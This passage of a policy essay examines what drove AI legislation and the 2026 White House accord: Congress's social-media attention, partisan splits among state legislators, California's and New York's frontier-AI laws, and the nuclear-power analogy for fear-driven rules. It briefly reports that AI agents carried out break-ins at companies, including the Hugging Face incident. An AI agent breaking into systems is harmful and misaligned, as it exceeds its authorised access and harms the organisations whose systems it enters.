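| Competition with other countries | 3.7% | 0.733 |

Schiff concludes that the public had no special influence over Congress's attention to ethics. That is right, but it would be wrong to say that the public had no influence on it. Chance could explain the difference between the estimates for innovation and ethics, and members of Congress posted about ethics only 413 times in three years, which makes a moderate effect hard to detect.

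Between 2017 and 2019, the share of Congress members' posts about AI that discussed ethics rose from almost none to about half. Over the same period, the share of the public's posts about AI that did so rose only from 5–6% to 8%. Much of Congress's interest in ethics must have come from sources other than the public, probably academics, campaign groups and the press.

People who put #AI in their posts are not typical voters, and many of them probably work in technology. An outside event could also have prompted both the public and Congress to post in the same week. Schiff acknowledges both problems. The data also end three years before ChatGPT and cover Congress's posts, not its votes. The study gives a reason to think public attention can help put AI on Congress's agenda, but it can't show what Congress will do about it.

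### How AI became a party issue in the states

State legislators initially agreed on a good deal about AI. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed 129 of them in late 2021 and early 2022 for *How new issues become polarized*, and 65% said it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. When they had to choose, 73% said AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern, and only a minority thought the risks would be easy to deal with. Only about 2% of the legislators contacted took part, so respondents may have been unusually interested in AI.

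The Democrats and Republicans disagreed, however, about what to do. Two-thirds of the Democrats wanted formal government regulation, compared with 38% of the Republicans. Half of the Democrats thought police use of AI carried more risks than benefits, compared with 18% of the Republicans. Jacobson and her co-authors think four things can turn a new issue into a party issue: how people define the problem, which remedy they propose, who speaks for it, and which older political argument it resembles.

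Political support for AI regulation can depend on the remedy proposed, as it did in Illinois. In 2019 the state's legislature required employers to tell applicants when AI would analyse their video interviews and to get their consent. Members of both parties voted for the law. Two years later, legislators proposed requiring employers who relied only on AI to choose whom to interview to report the race of the people they accepted and rejected. A group of Republicans voted against the proposal, even though it had no means of enforcement.

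In 2021, civil rights and consumer groups in Colorado supported a bill on discrimination in insurance pricing, while ten insurance associations opposed it or asked for exemptions. No academics testified, and the bill passed on a party-line vote. A year later, six academics spoke or wrote in favour of a bill to limit facial recognition, which won some Republican votes although its rules were stricter. The academics' support may not explain those votes, because the second bill also dealt with government agencies instead of private insurers and faced a much weaker industry lobby.

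The bail bond industry was the driving force behind a 2019 Idaho bill on software that estimates whether a defendant is safe to release before trial. Such software threatens companies that sell bail bonds because courts that use it may release more people without bail. The head of the companies' trade association helped to draft the bill. A representative of the state's defence lawyers objected that the existing bail system was already unfair to poor people, and called bias in the software "a theoretical potential problem". When some legislators doubted that the software was biased, the sponsor dropped the requirement to prove that it wasn't but kept one to make its workings public. Every legislator who voted supported the final bill.

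Public worry about biased software helped the Idaho bill, but bail companies had a much more practical reason to want it. Someone who saw only the unanimous vote could easily have mistaken it for a victory by people who warn about AI.

Jacobson and her co-authors suggest that keeping the problem vague can help win votes from both parties. They also warn that the agreement may be false, because one party sees a weak law as a first step and the other sees it as a way to avoid stronger ones. The 2015 letter had the same strength and weakness. A warning vague enough for everyone to support will not hold a coalition together once somebody proposes a rule.

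The evidence comes from five laws that three states passed before 2023, and the researchers did not study bills that failed. National politics has changed since then, and fear that AI will end humanity has grown among liberals but not among conservatives.

### From warning to rule in 2025 and 2026

Four explanations come up whenever a government acts on AI: voters were worried, something had gone wrong, the companies agreed, or experts persuaded policymakers. All four can be true at once, though the dates of events and the drafts of a policy can sometimes rule one out.

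California's governor, Gavin Newsom, decided differently on two similar AI bills. In September 2024 he vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent disasters and exposed them to lawsuits. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and protects employees who raise concerns.

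Public concern can't explain why Newsom vetoed the first bill but signed SB 53, because polls had found majorities for the first bill too. After his veto, he had asked a group of academics for advice, and SB 53 followed much of their report. The new bill was also much easier for companies to accept, and Anthropic endorsed it. Expert advice and company support could each explain the change, but because they came together, nobody can say which mattered more. Without the years of warnings, there would probably have been no bill at all.

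New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way after the legislature passed it in June 2025. The bill as passed covered large developers and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a version closer to California's law, with fines of up to $1 million and $3 million, and signed it that December. According to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

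The Hugging Face break-in happened seven months after Hochul signed the act, so it could not have influenced the act's passage. Worried voters may have helped the legislature pass the first version, but they didn't stop the fines from being cut by 90%, as one would expect when many people support a rule and few follow its details. OpenAI and Anthropic both spoke well of the final law while asking for a national one.

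The timing is less helpful for SB 315 in Illinois and the laws California enacted in September 2026. Illinois legislators normally finish their spring session by the end of May, and California's have to introduce most bills by February. Unless members rewrote an older bill, the July break-in can't have prompted these measures, though it could have affected late amendments or a governor's decision to sign. Legislators also copy each other, and the sponsors of three state laws were in close enough contact by September to write a joint letter about slowing AI down. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to compare each draft with what companies, experts and constituents had asked for at the time.

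On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord, which covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, although Trump called it "morally binding", as NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026).

About two weeks earlier, Trump had said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to Axios. Just before the signing, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported. Public opinion can hardly have changed much in two weeks. But the companies had just spent the summer dealing with break-ins by their own agents, and Amodei and Altman had both called for the industry to pace itself. Incidents and company support therefore explain the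 accord better than public pressure does.

Company support explains the accord's form, since a voluntary agreement can contain only what the companies accept. Public concern may also have played a part, because midterm elections were five weeks away and a president who rejects legislation may want to be seen acting. Only the people who negotiated the accord know how much that mattered. In October Trump named Jay Clayton to lead what he called a "Super Intelligence Force", but his appointment doesn't make the accord enforceable.

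Large majorities in polls wanted AI regulation both before and after Trump rejected it, but their support was not enough to produce a binding national rule. He may have judged that few people would base their vote on the issue, or he may have believed that slowing AI development would help China.

### Rules made in fear

Some people who take AI risks seriously also worry about what a frightened public might demand. Tuna, comparing AI with nuclear power, told Forbes India that early accidents led to nuclear energy being "essentially regulated out of existence" in the United States, which held back a technology that could have slowed climate change.

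The comparison is useful, but she overstates it. Nuclear plants still produce nearly a fifth of American electricity. Power companies were already cancelling reactors before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, because construction costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. The accident brought stricter rules that made new reactors slower and more expensive to build. Power companies burned more coal and gas as a result, and air pollution from coal has killed far more people than American reactors have. A safety rule can make people less safe if regulators consider only the danger that frightened them.

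An AI rule could go wrong in the same way. Suppose that after a break-in, a legislature bans companies from ever letting AI agents attack computer systems. The ban would also stop tests like the UK AI Security Institute's, in which researchers find out what an agent would do before a company releases it. Criminals would ignore the ban, while hospitals and banks would lose a way to find weaknesses in their own systems.

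Tuna thinks earlier, more thoughtful regulation could have prevented the accidents and so left nuclear power more room to develop. She does not conclude that people should keep quiet about the danger. Her argument is a good reply to people who want to wait for a disaster before discussing rules, because the weeks after a disaster are the worst time to write them. But legislators who act early know less about what the technology will do, so the evidence dilemma that Bengio and his colleagues describe remains.

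Weak rules can also target the wrong problem. Representative Flowers, a Democrat, argued during the Illinois debates that telling job applicants about AI might do nothing about racial discrimination and still give employers cover to use AI. A law like that can make voters complacent because they think the problem has been solved.

A legislature can lower both risks by starting with rules that produce evidence. It could require companies to report serious incidents and give independent testers access to their models, and have the law expire after five years unless members renew it. Members could then use the reports to decide whether to tighten the rules or drop them, without waiting for an accident.
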